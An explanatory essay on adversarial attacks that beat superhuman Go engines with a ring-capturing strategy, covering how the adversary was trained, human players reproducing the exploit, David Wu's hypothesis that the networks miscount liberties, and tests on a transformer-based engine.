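Wang and colleagues gave their adversary gray-box access, although KataGo's weights are public. Anyone who can run a copy of a program, even a commercial one, has this much access. It gives an attacker much more information than black-box access does. A gray-box attacker can enter any position directly and read off the probability KataGo gives to every possible reply, while a black-box attacker has to reach the position in a game and then sees only one move.

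*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack that needed less access. Its adversaries saw only the actions of their victims, which were simulated robots that compete in simple sports. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of attempts. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up, because the sight of its contorted body disrupted the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99%.

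Both projects assume that the victim never changes, which makes the attacker's task much easier. If the victim's policy π is fixed, the victim becomes part of the environment:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the adversary's action and b is the victim's. T gives the next state of the two-player game, and T′ gives the next state from the adversary's side. Because the victim doesn't learn, the adversary faces a one-player problem, which standard training methods can try to solve by trial and error.

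The robot experiments show that attackers don't always need a network's outputs to find an exploit. But these attackers still needed a lot of practice against the victims (20 million time steps, under 3% of the victims' own training), and the victims were far from superhuman.

### How the adversary trains

KataGo learns by playing against itself, while the adversary learns by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, a procedure Wang and colleagues call victim-play. They train the adversary only on positions where it is to move, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

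The adversary's network starts with random weights because starting from KataGo's would have required white-box access. Random weights also make the adversary more likely to explore strange strategies than to become a slightly better ordinary player. But a random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so the results alone teach it very little. It can still learn from its losses because, like KataGo's network, it also trains on side tasks such as predicting who will own each point. It is much smaller than KataGo's network and needs roughly one-fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position.

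The adversary looks ahead with a modified tree search called Adversarial MCTS. Ordinary tree search models the opponent as choosing whatever reply looks best to the searching player. This is sensible when a program plays itself, but it misses traps that only a particular opponent would fall into. Adversarial MCTS uses KataGo's usual formula on the adversary's turns, and on the victim's turns it samples a reply from the move probabilities given by the victim's network.

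Suppose the adversary is considering a move that sets a trap. If the opponent finds the right answer, the adversary's chance of winning is 2%, and otherwise it is 98%. An ordinary search would assume the right answer and value the move at about 2%. But if KataGo's network gives the right answer a probability of only 10%, Adversarial MCTS values the move at

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 2% = 88.4%

and plays it. Against a competent human the same move would be a blunder, which helps to explain why the adversary is so bad at Go in general.

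The researchers also needed opponents that the adversary could learn to beat early on. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the researchers built a 28-stage curriculum. It began with an early, weak network that played without search and moved through nine more networks to Latest. The remaining stages kept that network and increased its search from 2 visits per move to 4, 8 and eventually 131,072. The adversary moved up a stage when it won more than half its games, or more than 75% once Latest began to search.

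A Go expert on the team sampled games from different points in training. Early on, the adversary beat the weakest network with short-range captures that followed no recognisable plan. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring stronger networks into building large groups with few liberties, though only some of these groups were rings. By 270 million steps it mostly used rings, but it still struggled against victims that used search. It learned to set traps deep enough to catch those victims only toward 500 million steps.

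### What the search cost

The final adversary took about 14% as much compute to train as KataGo, but two earlier and cheaper versions were already dangerous:

| V100 days of training | Share of KataGo's compute | Win rate against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The adversary played about 1.01 million training games, fewer than 2% as many as KataGo. It used a much larger fraction of KataGo's training compute because the victims in the last stages searched many positions before each move.

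"Millions of queries" is, if anything, too low a figure. At 600 visits per move and roughly a hundred moves of its own per game, the adversary would have made some 60 billion visits during training, many of which required querying the victim's network. This is a rough estimate because about two-thirds of the games were on smaller boards and game length varies.

### The skeptical argument

In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter thought the post's framing misleading. It suggested that people had become able to beat KataGo, when they were carrying out a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found at great computational expense. As a general argument against reading much into the attack, the objection has three premises:

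1. Real opponents can't query a player millions of times.
2. Real players adapt when they keep losing in the same way.
3. Any player, however good, might lose to someone who had studied them this thoroughly.

If all three are true, KataGo's losses may say more about the attacker's advantages than about AI.

The premise about queries is true of people but not of KataGo, which anyone can download and run. Online players who never download it still have some of the same advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that people on Go servers can play the same bot repeatedly and adjust their strategy, while the bot stays the same. They give this as a reason not to take the bots' rankings there at face value.

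The premise is stronger for a system that a company keeps on its own servers. An attacker would probably not have a series of older, weaker versions to practise on, and might not be able to see move probabilities either. Wang and colleagues suggest getting around the second problem by training a separate network to predict the victim's moves and consulting it during the search. In principle, an attacker could build such a predictor just by watching the victim play. But a team that did something similar for simpler control tasks needed tens of millions of time steps, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to take more.

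KataGo does differ from a human player in that it doesn't adapt during play. But repeating a losing mistake until someone retrains it is a weakness that a human opponent would not have, so the difference is hardly a defence of KataGo. Assuming a fixed victim is also realistic. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. Whether a Go program that updated itself during play would be safe is a separate question that belongs with the other defenses.

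The remaining premise, that any player might lose when studied this way, is the hardest to assess, because nobody can run a human player 60 billion times. Wang and colleagues let the public play their adversary on KGS for a month. It played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level, so ordinary players don't share KataGo's weakness. But the adversary had trained against KataGo, and in these games it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. An adversary trained against one particular person might find a quite different weakness.

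### The simulated Carlsen

The last premise underlies the comparison with a simulated Magnus Carlsen, whom a challenger could query millions of times before playing the real one. The commenter who made the comparison had also objected to the post's framing, and argued that with enough help from an engine, the challenger is no longer the one playing.

The other side of the exchange regarded this as ordinary preparation. If a friend finds the winning line, or the challenger reads it in a book that Carlsen missed, the challenger still gets credit for the win. Chess players win by knowing things that their opponents don't, wherever they learned them.

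The defender of preparation also addressed the simulation itself, arguing that moves supplied during the game would be cheating, but that before the game the computer can only give a player what a person can remember. Nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning variations, so the computer has to compress what it has found into ideas that work in many positions. When a human trainer teaches such ideas, players call them tactics or strategies, and the student still has to learn to apply them.

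This is a good answer to who deserves credit for the win, but a player can deserve full credit for exploiting a very narrow flaw. The dispute is about KataGo's weakness, so what matters is how bad its mistake was. An opening that Carlsen's opponent has prepared for months may set problems that would trouble any grandmaster. In the game that the team's expert analysed, KataGo lost a ring of stones that a person with a few months' experience might have saved. Long preparation explains how the adversary learned to steer the game to that point, but not why KataGo then failed to defend the ring.

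The point about compression also suggests testing whether a person can use the exploit without a computer's help. An exploit that depends on exact sequences of moves, or on constantly checking the victim's network, should be useless to them.

### Wins without a computer

Kellin Pelrine ran this test after learning the attack from the adversary's game records. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he was a 6-dan amateur when he was active in tournaments, comparable to an international master in chess. That makes him far stronger than most Go players, though not a professional.

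His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot that had no connection with the researchers and was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Wang and colleagues report that he won 14 of 15 games (93%). With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to nearly 100%, but even a 68% win rate would be extraordinary for an amateur.

Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with a nine-stone handicap would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

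His method has three steps:

1. Place a small group where the program will want to surround it, so that the surrounding stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring, loosely at first.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program notices the danger and defends.

Throughout, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises carrying on even if counting liberties suggests that the ring will win the capturing race, because the program tends to play elsewhere instead of defending the ring.

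In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. At move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 KataGo could no longer save any of the stones there and resigned. Against Leela Zero, he passed up a safer connecting move to attempt the encirclement. Leela Zero could have escaped by capturing one of the groups around its ring, but it didn't, and it resigned at move 199.

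The nine-stone game was messier. JBXKata005 had Pelrine's inner group surrounded from the start, which made the setup slightly harder. By move 141 Pelrine had encircled the bot's surrounding stones, but his encirclement had many gaps. The bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important stones, but did neither. By move 227 the bot had lost its ring around Pelrine's group, and it resigned.

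Pelrine was following a plan and adjusting it when the opponent or starting position changed. The large handicap and visible defects make it unlikely that he was reproducing exact positions from the adversary's games. Other people have since used the plan too. Wang and colleagues list independent wins by human players against KataGo and four other engines, and in the discussion thread Tony Wang mentioned a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving nine stones. Tseng and colleagues report that an expert could also copy later attacks on versions of KataGo trained to resist the original attack.

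### What the human wins leave open

These games show that a person can use the attack without access to KataGo's network, but they don't show that anyone could have discovered it without that access.

The exploit may have been hard to discover partly because it required turning a known kind of mistake into a plan. Wang and colleagues list rings among the situations that Go programs are known to misjudge, a list based largely on conversations with David Wu. They heard of this weakness only after they had trained the adversary, and they add that nobody knew a player could exploit it consistently. Someone who noticed KataGo misjudging a ring might well have dismissed it as a rare accident. To exploit the mistake, they would also have had to learn how to make KataGo build a ring in every game.

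The claim that attackers need to run the victim to find such an exploit still holds for KataGo. Taken literally, it fails for Leela Zero, because the adversary that Pelrine learned from had never trained against Leela Zero. A skeptic could reasonably reply that the two programs are close relatives, and that an attacker still needs access to a sufficiently similar program. But that requirement would protect the victim much less. Pelrine's games alone don't show how far the attack carries over to other engines, but trained adversaries provide further evidence.

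The human wins also show that the computation behind the attack only had to be done once. The researchers used 2,223 V100 GPU-days to find the exploit, but after they published the games, a strong player could learn to use it by studying them. Restricting access to a system therefore helps only if it stops everyone who might find a flaw and pass it on.

### An attacker who adds stones to the board

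A complaint about the attacker's powers is much stronger against work that tests Go programs without training an opponent. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from finished games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program now blundered.

They used a strong version of KataGo with 800 visits per move as an examiner to decide which stones were meaningless. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay in territory that already belonged to one side and adding it changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points. The attack succeeded if the program chose a sound move in the original position but, after the change, chose one that lost at least 50 points by the examiner's estimate. The original move also had to remain good in the new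 position. A game counted as a success if it contained at least one such position.

Both without search and with 25 visits, KataGo failed in all 19 games of a set that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With 50 visits, adding two stones still caused a blunder in 13 of the 19 games (68%), while adding one did so in only 21%. These settings are all below 64 visits, the lower estimate for superhuman play, so the results are weak evidence about KataGo at full strength.

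Lan and colleagues asked three amateurs to check 100 of their examples. In 90 of them, the amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. For attacks on networks without search, they could always see that the program's new move was wrong if they were shown the original move as a hint. For programs that searched, they could see this in only 70% of cases because the mistakes were subtler.

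The added stones probably had some of their effect through the record of recent moves, which the network receives along with the board. In one example, KataGo's network found the right move when the record showed a relevant white stone as the last one played. Averaging the network's outputs for the original record and a rearranged one reduced the attack's success rate against the network without search from 84% to 58% for one added stone, and from 100% to 89% for two.

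Wang and colleagues object that these histories are unrealistic because in them the program has just chosen to waste a move, which it might never do. An attacker who could dictate the program's moves would also not need a subtle trick, since they could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to lead a program into the positions they found, and describe this as an open problem.

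A position that Wang and colleagues constructed by hand has the same limitation, because KataGo would be very unlikely to reach it in a real game. Black's stones stand in separate columns, and Black can always win by joining them into a wall that traps a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black must connect those two at once. Otherwise, Black can connect any pair. When KataGo played both sides, Black still lost 40% of the time. Since designing the position took no machine search, people can find blind spots of this sort by thinking about them.

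Gray-box access gives an attacker knowledge before the game starts, but it doesn't change the game itself, as adding stones or choosing the starting position would. The cyclic adversary can do neither of these things; it starts with an empty board, and KataGo chooses where to place every stone of the ring.

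## The explanation by miscounted liberties

David Wu has proposed that KataGo misjudges rings because its network counts a ring's liberties more than once, so a group about to be captured looks very safe. He set this out in early 2023, posting as "polytope" in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

### Counts passed from stone to stone

A convolutional network holds many numbers for each point on the board. A channel is a map of the board with one of these numbers at each point, and the KataGo network called Latest has 256 channels at each layer. Each layer recalculates the numbers at a point from those in the three-by-three square around it. Information therefore moves only one point per convolution, so connecting stones at opposite ends of a large group takes many convolutions. Wu compares the process to a game of telephone.

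He suggests that some channels carry liberty counts along the connected stones of a group. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own, to the north. It receives a count of 3 from the stone to its east and a count of 1 from the stone to its west. It then passes 3 + 1 = 4 to the west and 1 + 1 = 2 to the east. Written as a formula, the count that stone u passes to a neighbouring stone v is

m(u→v) = ℓ(u) + the sum of m(w→u) over all of u's other neighbours w

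Here ℓ(u) is the number of empty points next to u, and "neighbours" means adjacent stones of the same group. The formula leaves out the count v sent, so a count never goes straight back to the stone it came from.

This works for a group that branches like a tree, because there is only one route between any two of its stones, though liberties that touch several stones need a correction. In a ring, there is a second route, so a count can travel back to the stone where it started and be counted again.

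A made-up example shows the size of the error. Each of 12 stones has one liberty, and the counts pass in one direction only. At every step, each stone adds its own liberty to the count that the stone behind it held one step earlier. The table compares the last stone of a straight row with any stone of a ring.

| Steps | Count at the end of a row of 12 | Count at any stone in a ring of 12 |
|---|---|---|
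| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 24 | 12 | 24 |
| 36 | 12 | 36 |

Both groups have 12 liberties. The count for the row reaches 12 and stays there, while the count for the ring grows by another 12 with every lap. If counts travelled in both directions, as Wu suggests, the error would start sooner, because the counts from the two sides would begin to overlap halfway round.

Go networks are deep enough for this to happen. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) describes Leela Zero's strongest network, which has 40 blocks with two convolutions each. Information can therefore travel at most 80 points, enough for four laps of a 20-stone ring. Latest also has 40 blocks.

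### Two concepts of a liberty count

Wu later described the problem as a choice between two concepts that a network might learn:

- **The set count** is the number of different empty points next to the group. This is what the rules of Go mean by liberties.
- **The running sum** starts at one stone, adds the empty points beside it, and does the same for each neighbouring stone without turning back. It includes a penalty for an empty point that the group touches from several sides.

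The set count is mathematically more elegant, but Wu considers the running sum simpler to compute. To turn the running sum into the set count, a program would have to remember which stones and empty points it had already visited, which takes extra memory. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a network without checking for points already visited. That code is shorter and works on trees, but it fails on loops.

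To remember, a network would have to store with each count where its liberties came from or which parts of the ring the count had already covered. Wu expects this method to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn.

### Why rare positions would not correct the error

Training rewards the network for being right on average over the games it sees. Wu guesses that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He bases this partly on professional Go, where a notable case comes up only every few years and Go commentators usually report it. If so, the running sum would give a good enough answer in more than 99.9% of games.

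Learning the set count might have reduced the network's average error very little. Wu's guess allows at most 57,000 vulnerable rings in Latest's 57 million training games, or one per 1,000 games. If errors were equally large in all games, removing them completely from 0.1% of games would reduce the average error by 0.1%. Using the same capacity to reduce the error by 1% in every game would reduce the average ten times as much. Even with 57,000 vulnerable rings, training might therefore have favoured the method that uses less capacity.

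By contrast, a small loop such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye fits within the reach of a few layers and appears constantly. The network also has to recognise such rings to count a group's eyes.

Wu found some support for his estimate when he added ring positions to KataGo's training. He wrote that they made up a few tenths of a percent of the starting positions. (He may have increased the share since December, when it was about 0.08%.) Within two months, he wrote, the network's judgement of many rings had changed dramatically, and he inferred that rings had previously made up a much smaller share. The improvement shows that the network could learn more about rings than ordinary self-play had taught it, but it doesn't show that miscounted liberties had been the problem.

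### Breaking the ring

If the ring causes the error, breaking the ring should remove the error even when nothing else important changes. The diagram shows such an edit to the ring from the first section, with X for black stones and O for white.

```
    Ring intact             Ring broken

. O O O O O O O .       . O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O       O X X X X X X O O
O X O O O O O X O       O X O O O O O X O
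O X O . O . O X O       O X O . O . O X O
O X O O O O O X O       O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O       O X X X X X X X O
. O O O O * O O .       . O O O O * O O .
```

On the right, a white stone replaces the black one in the top right corner. The other 19 black stones still form a single group with one liberty, at the asterisk, but they no longer form a loop. The white stones inside touch the new white stone only diagonally, so they remain cut off from those outside.

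Wu made edits of this kind to many positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment went away. This happened whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. The tests were informal, and he did not say how many positions he tried.

Wang and colleagues edited three positions: one they built by hand, one from a game that one of them had played against KataGo, and one adapted from a game between KataGo and the adversary. In each, they broke the ring or left it unfinished by swapping the colours of one or two stones or moving one stone one space. The edits did not change the best move or which groups were alive, and they changed the score by at most a point. In the first two positions, where the ring was already dead, many versions of KataGo's network gave drastically different evaluations before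 and after the edit.

This is strong evidence that the closed shape matters. It also rules out the simpler explanation that KataGo can't judge a large surrounded group, since the group is just as large and surrounded after the edit. But anything else the network computes by passing information along stones could go wrong in the same way, so the test does not show that the error is in counting liberties.

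### Activity inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for where in the network the error arises. They compared the activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer, in nine versions of KataGo, with Latest in the middle of the series. The two most recent versions had trained on ring positions. All nine judged the positions without search.

The newest version and Latest processed a ring in much the same way up to about layer 11. The difference then grew, becoming pronounced around layers 16 to 22. At layer 26, two channels, labelled M4 and K15, stood out because their activations differed over the entire board.

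The same two channels stood out when the researchers gave Latest an intact ring and then a broken one, though the contrast was weaker for a ring that was safe anyway. As a control, they changed an irrelevant stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual. So the channels respond to whether the ring is closed, not to every change on the board.

The difference appears late, which fits Wu's account. A count that spreads two points per block would need ten blocks to get around a ring of 20 stones, so double counting couldn't affect the earliest layers. But most explanations involving a large shape would also predict some delay.

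Wang and colleagues caution that the two channels "may not be the root cause", since the versions already diverge several layers earlier. The channels may well encode the network's evaluation of the ring rather than the liberty count that produces it. Their activations change sign depending on whose turn it is, as expected of a signal about who is winning. Settling this would require altering the channels during a calculation and checking whether KataGo's evaluation of the ring changes.

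### Doubts about the count

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that miscounted liberties "can't be the whole story", because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his explanation. He reasoned that the large ring must cause the failures, since KataGo handles interior liberties without one and consistently fails with one. His reply answers the objection, which would count only against the claim that KataGo can't handle interior liberties at all.

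It is odd that KataGo's network would miscount liberties, because a separate hand-written routine supplies ordinary liberty counts as part of its input. Wang and colleagues say the developers added this input because Go programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group could be captured within a move or two.

In comments on Du's study, Wu says he expects strong networks to rely mostly on what he calls fighting liberties, the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group may have two literal liberties but three fighting liberties if the opponent must first make a preparatory move to avoid being captured. The number can also depend on which enemy group the group is racing against. A literal count in the input doesn't provide this number, so the network would still have to add up information along the stones. Leela Zero, which receives only the positions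 of the stones and whose turn it is, also loses rings, so the hand-written count isn't the cause of the problem.

KataGo is also not purely local. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes global pooling, which takes the average and the maximum of a channel over the whole board at a few places in the network and passes the results to every point on the board. In principle, this could produce a correct count. If a channel held a 1 at each liberty of a single group and a 0 everywhere else, its average multiplied by the 361 points of the board would be the set count, whatever the group's shape. But a board usually contains many groups, and one average combines them all. The correct method is still not easy to learn, because the network would first have to separate the ring's liberties from those of other groups, which is much of the original problem.

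Wang and colleagues suspect that the network treated the adversary's ring as closed even when it was one stone short. Under a strict version of Wu's rule, though, the gap should stop the count. A looser version could allow counts to cross gaps between stones that the opponent can't realistically separate, which Go players also treat as connected. That would fit the idea of fighting liberties, but it would make the hypothesis harder to refute, because nobody has specified which gaps a count can cross.

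"Miscounted liberties" may be too narrow a name for the error, because Wu suspects that the network also miscounts eyes. He advised researchers to study eyes first. Overcounting liberties won't necessarily make the network rate a group as safe, since a group without eyes will die however many liberties it has if all the surrounding groups are permanently alive. Overcounting eyes should have a clearer effect, because a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive in the training games. If a ring has one eye and the network counts it again after a lap, the total reaches two and the group looks permanently safe.

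Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was qualitatively right, meaning that convolutional networks and scarce data are the main reason for the failure, even if some details are wrong. But he called the running sum a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation". The role of convolutional networks has since come into doubt, because *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that an engine built on a transformer, which doesn't depend on convolutions, also loses to cyclic attacks.

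### What interpretability research has found

In an interpretability study, Du tried to work out which calculations inside Leela Zero produce its behaviour in ladders, where one extra stone in the path can let the defender escape. She chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo's hand-written inputs already include information about ladders.

Her experiment used pairs of boards that differed only in whether such a stone was present. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without the stone and about 3% with it. Du then copied activations from the board with the stone into the network's calculation for the board without it. Replacing a single channel in the first five layers produced 80% of the full change in log probability. The next most influential channel produced only 16%.

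As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on rings. Du listed liberty counting as an open problem in 2023 and suggested that solving it might explain the cyclic attack. Two people had made a preliminary attempt during a training programme but had not got far. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Du thought a rough explanation was probably within reach.

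Her study is also a reason to be cautious about KataGo's two conspicuous channels. The influential ladder channel in Leela Zero looked like a ladder detector, but its activations hardly changed when she moved a stone so that the board had no ladder. It was detecting some other feature that mattered for ladders.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) examines a Go network with transformer layers, which can relate distant points directly. In a game with a circular pattern, the network's attention at one point fell only on white stones that would survive to the end, although they were spread across the board. The paper describes this as extremely difficult for convolutional networks. The result shows that transformer layers can pick out relevant stones at a distance. However, it comes from a single chosen game and does not show whether the layers count a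 ring's liberties correctly.

### What follows if Wu is right

A confirmed miscounting error would support the view that the exploit is a narrow artifact. The exploit would have a single cause, simple enough to describe in a sentence, and the error would matter only in positions that almost never arise by accident. Developers would also know which positions to add to the training data, although Tseng and colleagues found that attacks using larger, oblong rings still beat a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions.

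On the other hand, KataGo would lack a concept that beginners learn in their first lesson. A beginner who isn't sure how many liberties a ring of stones has can count each empty point in turn and stop on returning to the first. KataGo became far stronger than any human without learning anything equivalent. Its results in normal play didn't reveal this, because a running sum of liberties and a count of distinct liberties agree in nearly every game.

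The process behind the error doesn't depend on rings either. When a simple rule gives the right answer on almost all the training data, training may produce a network that relies on it. Ladders are a similar case. Du found that Leela Zero evaluated them much less accurately when the starting pattern was shorter or longer than usual, which she attributed to the rarity of long ladders in its training games. ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders too, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

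Wu's comments on Du's study also make the flaw look less isolated. He cited older positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. He concluded that these networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics", with many rare cases that nothing in training forces them to get right. The adversary's earlier wins against large groups that were not rings fit this description. KataGo, playing without search, often made the fatal mistake of filling one of its own last two liberties to keep its stones connected.

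An attacker can exploit a rare error only if they can cause it, as they can with the ring. We don't know how many other rare errors attackers can cause, and we couldn't learn this from an explanation of the ring error.

### The dispute over natural abstractions

Some people who discussed Wu's explanation were more interested in the natural abstraction hypothesis than in Go. A commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* stated a strong version of it, that any learner must converge on certain concepts. People who work on AI alignment care about this because it would be easier to tell an AI what people want if it already used the same concepts as humans.

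Liberties look like an ideal test case because Go has simple rules and few basic concepts. The post's writer had been certain that programs like AlphaGo must have learned those concepts robustly, and thought KataGo's failure counted against the hypothesis. The commenter agreed and thought it counted heavily. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, a learner shouldn't settle on a concept that is extremely close to the natural one but still different. KataGo seemed to have done that, and the difference was large enough for much weaker players to exploit it and win.

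Wu's two concepts offer a partial defence. If both are simple and ordinary games hardly ever distinguish them, a network can learn one rather than the other because it is slightly easier to learn. On this view, KataGo found a natural concept that differs from the one humans use. But "natural" then depends on the learner. A person who can point and remember finds the set count easy, while a network that passes numbers between neighbouring points may find the running sum easier. Other Go engines also misjudge rings, so the programs may have converged on a concept that humans don't share.

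Another commenter argued that natural abstractions are real but hard to find, and that finding them depends on capability. The commenter who had called the failure a strike objected that it makes little sense to call a concept natural if it is no easier to find than a corrupted version of it. KataGo also poses a problem for the appeal to capability, because it surpassed every human at Go without finding the concept.

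One participant had the opposite intuition and saw the adversary's discovery as another case of natural abstraction, this time applied to KataGo's errors. The post's writer tried to spell this out by pointing out that the adversary found a plan that people can describe in terms of living groups and capturing races, and then copy. It might have won instead through a long series of slightly odd moves with no pattern that a person could name. This suggests that humans and programs can detect some of the same structure in Go. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the people describing the plan already had those terms, and the adversary may represent it quite differently.

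A further reply conceded that the result weakens the claim that learners converge automatically, but argued that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and would get closer with more robust training. This is compatible with Wu's account, in which missing data caused much of the error. It also gives up the strong version of the hypothesis, because whether a learner acquires the human concept would then depend on someone knowing which rare cases to show it.

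## Whether convolutional networks or self-play is to blame

Wu blames a combination of convolutional networks and self-play games that contain too few rings to correct them. The engines that lost to the cyclic attack in 2023 probably all had both, so those losses could not show which one mattered. In a 2025 AAAI conference paper, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine by self-play, as KataGo's developers do, but replaced the convolutional part of its network with a vision transformer.

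### Neighbouring points and distant ones

Each of KataGo's convolutions reads a square only three points wide, called the kernel. Information about a stone on one edge of the board therefore needs 18 convolutions to reach the opposite edge, unless one of the network's few whole-board averages carries it.

A transformer uses an operation called attention, which lets every location draw on every other location within one layer. A vision transformer first cuts an image, or in this case a Go board, into patches. For each patch i, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). It then updates the patch using

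out(i) = the sum over all patches j of a(i, j) · v(j)

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / the sum over all patches m of exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the weights a(i, j) add up to 1 for each i. Patch j gets a large weight if its key matches patch i's query, and the formula has no term for the distance between them. Training therefore determines which parts of the board affect each other, whereas a convolution's kernel fixes this in advance.

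A network with attention still has to follow a chain of stones to recognize a ring. It can compare two distant black stones immediately, but whether they belong to one group depends on the stones between them. In principle, it could follow the chain quickly if each layer joined stretches of stones that earlier layers had already linked. The stretches could then double in length with each layer, so five layers would cover a ring of 20 stones, but training might not find such a method.

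### What each explanation predicts

If the flaw requires convolution, a transformer trained by self-play should judge ring-shaped groups about as well as it judges other large groups, and an adversary retrained against it should find no ring error to exploit. If self-play is enough to cause the flaw, the transformer should have it too, but a convolutional network trained on many varied rings should not.

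Enlarging the kernels is a less drastic test. One trial was inconclusive, and in the discussion of their July 2023 post the researchers said they were considering training a transformer from scratch because it would give a cleaner answer. Larger kernels would be a poor test of Wu's account in any case. With five-by-five kernels, information moves two points per convolution instead of one, so a liberty count could travel around a ring in half as many steps. It could also start a second lap sooner, and nothing about a larger kernel would stop the count after the first.

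### A transformer that learned from its own games

Tseng and colleagues' engine has 16 layers, each with six attention heads that run in parallel. It takes the same inputs as KataGo and reuses KataGo's output layers. It divides the board into patches of two points by two, so a full board, padded to 20 by 20, becomes 100 patches.

The researchers began with a 4-layer network and moved to 8 layers and then 16 when progress slowed. Each larger network first studied its predecessor's games and then played its own. All the training games came from transformers, which matters because a network that learned from KataGo's games might have inherited KataGo's mistakes. The whole run took an estimated 563 V100 GPU-days, around 3% of what KataGo's 2022 network needed. (It actually used 1,247, but the researchers subtracted the cost of an inefficient number format.)

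The engine needs much more search than KataGo to play well. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 Elo with 32,768 visits per move, just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024. With 65,536 visits, the estimate rises to 3,974.

They also tested it against people, again at 65,536 visits but with the search split over 64 threads, which lowers its estimated rating to about 3,848. In 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server, it climbed as high as ninth place. *Vision transformer*, a page on the research team's website, describes three games against professionals. The engine beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points, then lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, and won the rematch by 4 points. Three games are too few to confirm the rating, but they make it unlikely that the engine is much weaker than estimated.

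### The ring attack on the transformer

The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the engine used 512 visits, far less search than the engine needs to match top humans. The adversary plays at a novice's level, so ordinary skill is a poor explanation for any of its wins. In the winning games that *Vision transformer* shows, it finished between 86.5 and 130.5 points ahead.

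Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, starting the transformer at one visit and doubling its visits up to 2,048. The retrained adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum it had faced in training.

The adversary still captures rings, though it tends to set them up in the centre of a crowded board. In one game it claimed the centre for its inner group at move 17, and the transformer completed a ring around that group at move 248. The transformer captured the inner group at move 255, which should have ended the danger, but the adversary placed new stones inside. By move 283 the ring could not be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

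The adversary's extra training took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer it attacked. Including its original training, the adversary used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer. Although the experiment is good evidence about the cause of the flaw, it is therefore poor evidence that such flaws take little compute to find.

Kellin Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at 65,536 visits. According to Tseng and colleagues, this was the easiest of his attacks on the engines they studied. By move 56 he had laid out a loose square of stones as the inner group. He then gave the groups around the ring plenty of liberties, so that the engine would have to notice the danger early to escape. After move 208 the engine had no way out, and it resigned at move 244.

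### A comparison network and a small board

As a control, the researchers trained a 10-block convolutional network in nearly the same way as the 8-layer transformer, and it ended up about as strong. The adversary they had retrained against the transformer was highly effective against this network too. Attacks therefore transfer in both directions between convolutional networks and the transformer, which suggests that the two types misjudge rings for related reasons.

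The vulnerability appeared early in training in both networks and did not decline. Versions that played better Go generally lost more often to the original adversary, probably because a weak network has no settled way of judging large groups and becomes exploitable once it learns a method that works in ordinary games. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust.

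They also considered whether 16 layers are too few to evaluate a ring that covers much of the board. If so, a smaller board should help, because the ring is shorter. But the retrained adversary still won with rings on 13-by-13 boards, close to the smallest size, 12-by-12, on which the original adversary beats KataGo.

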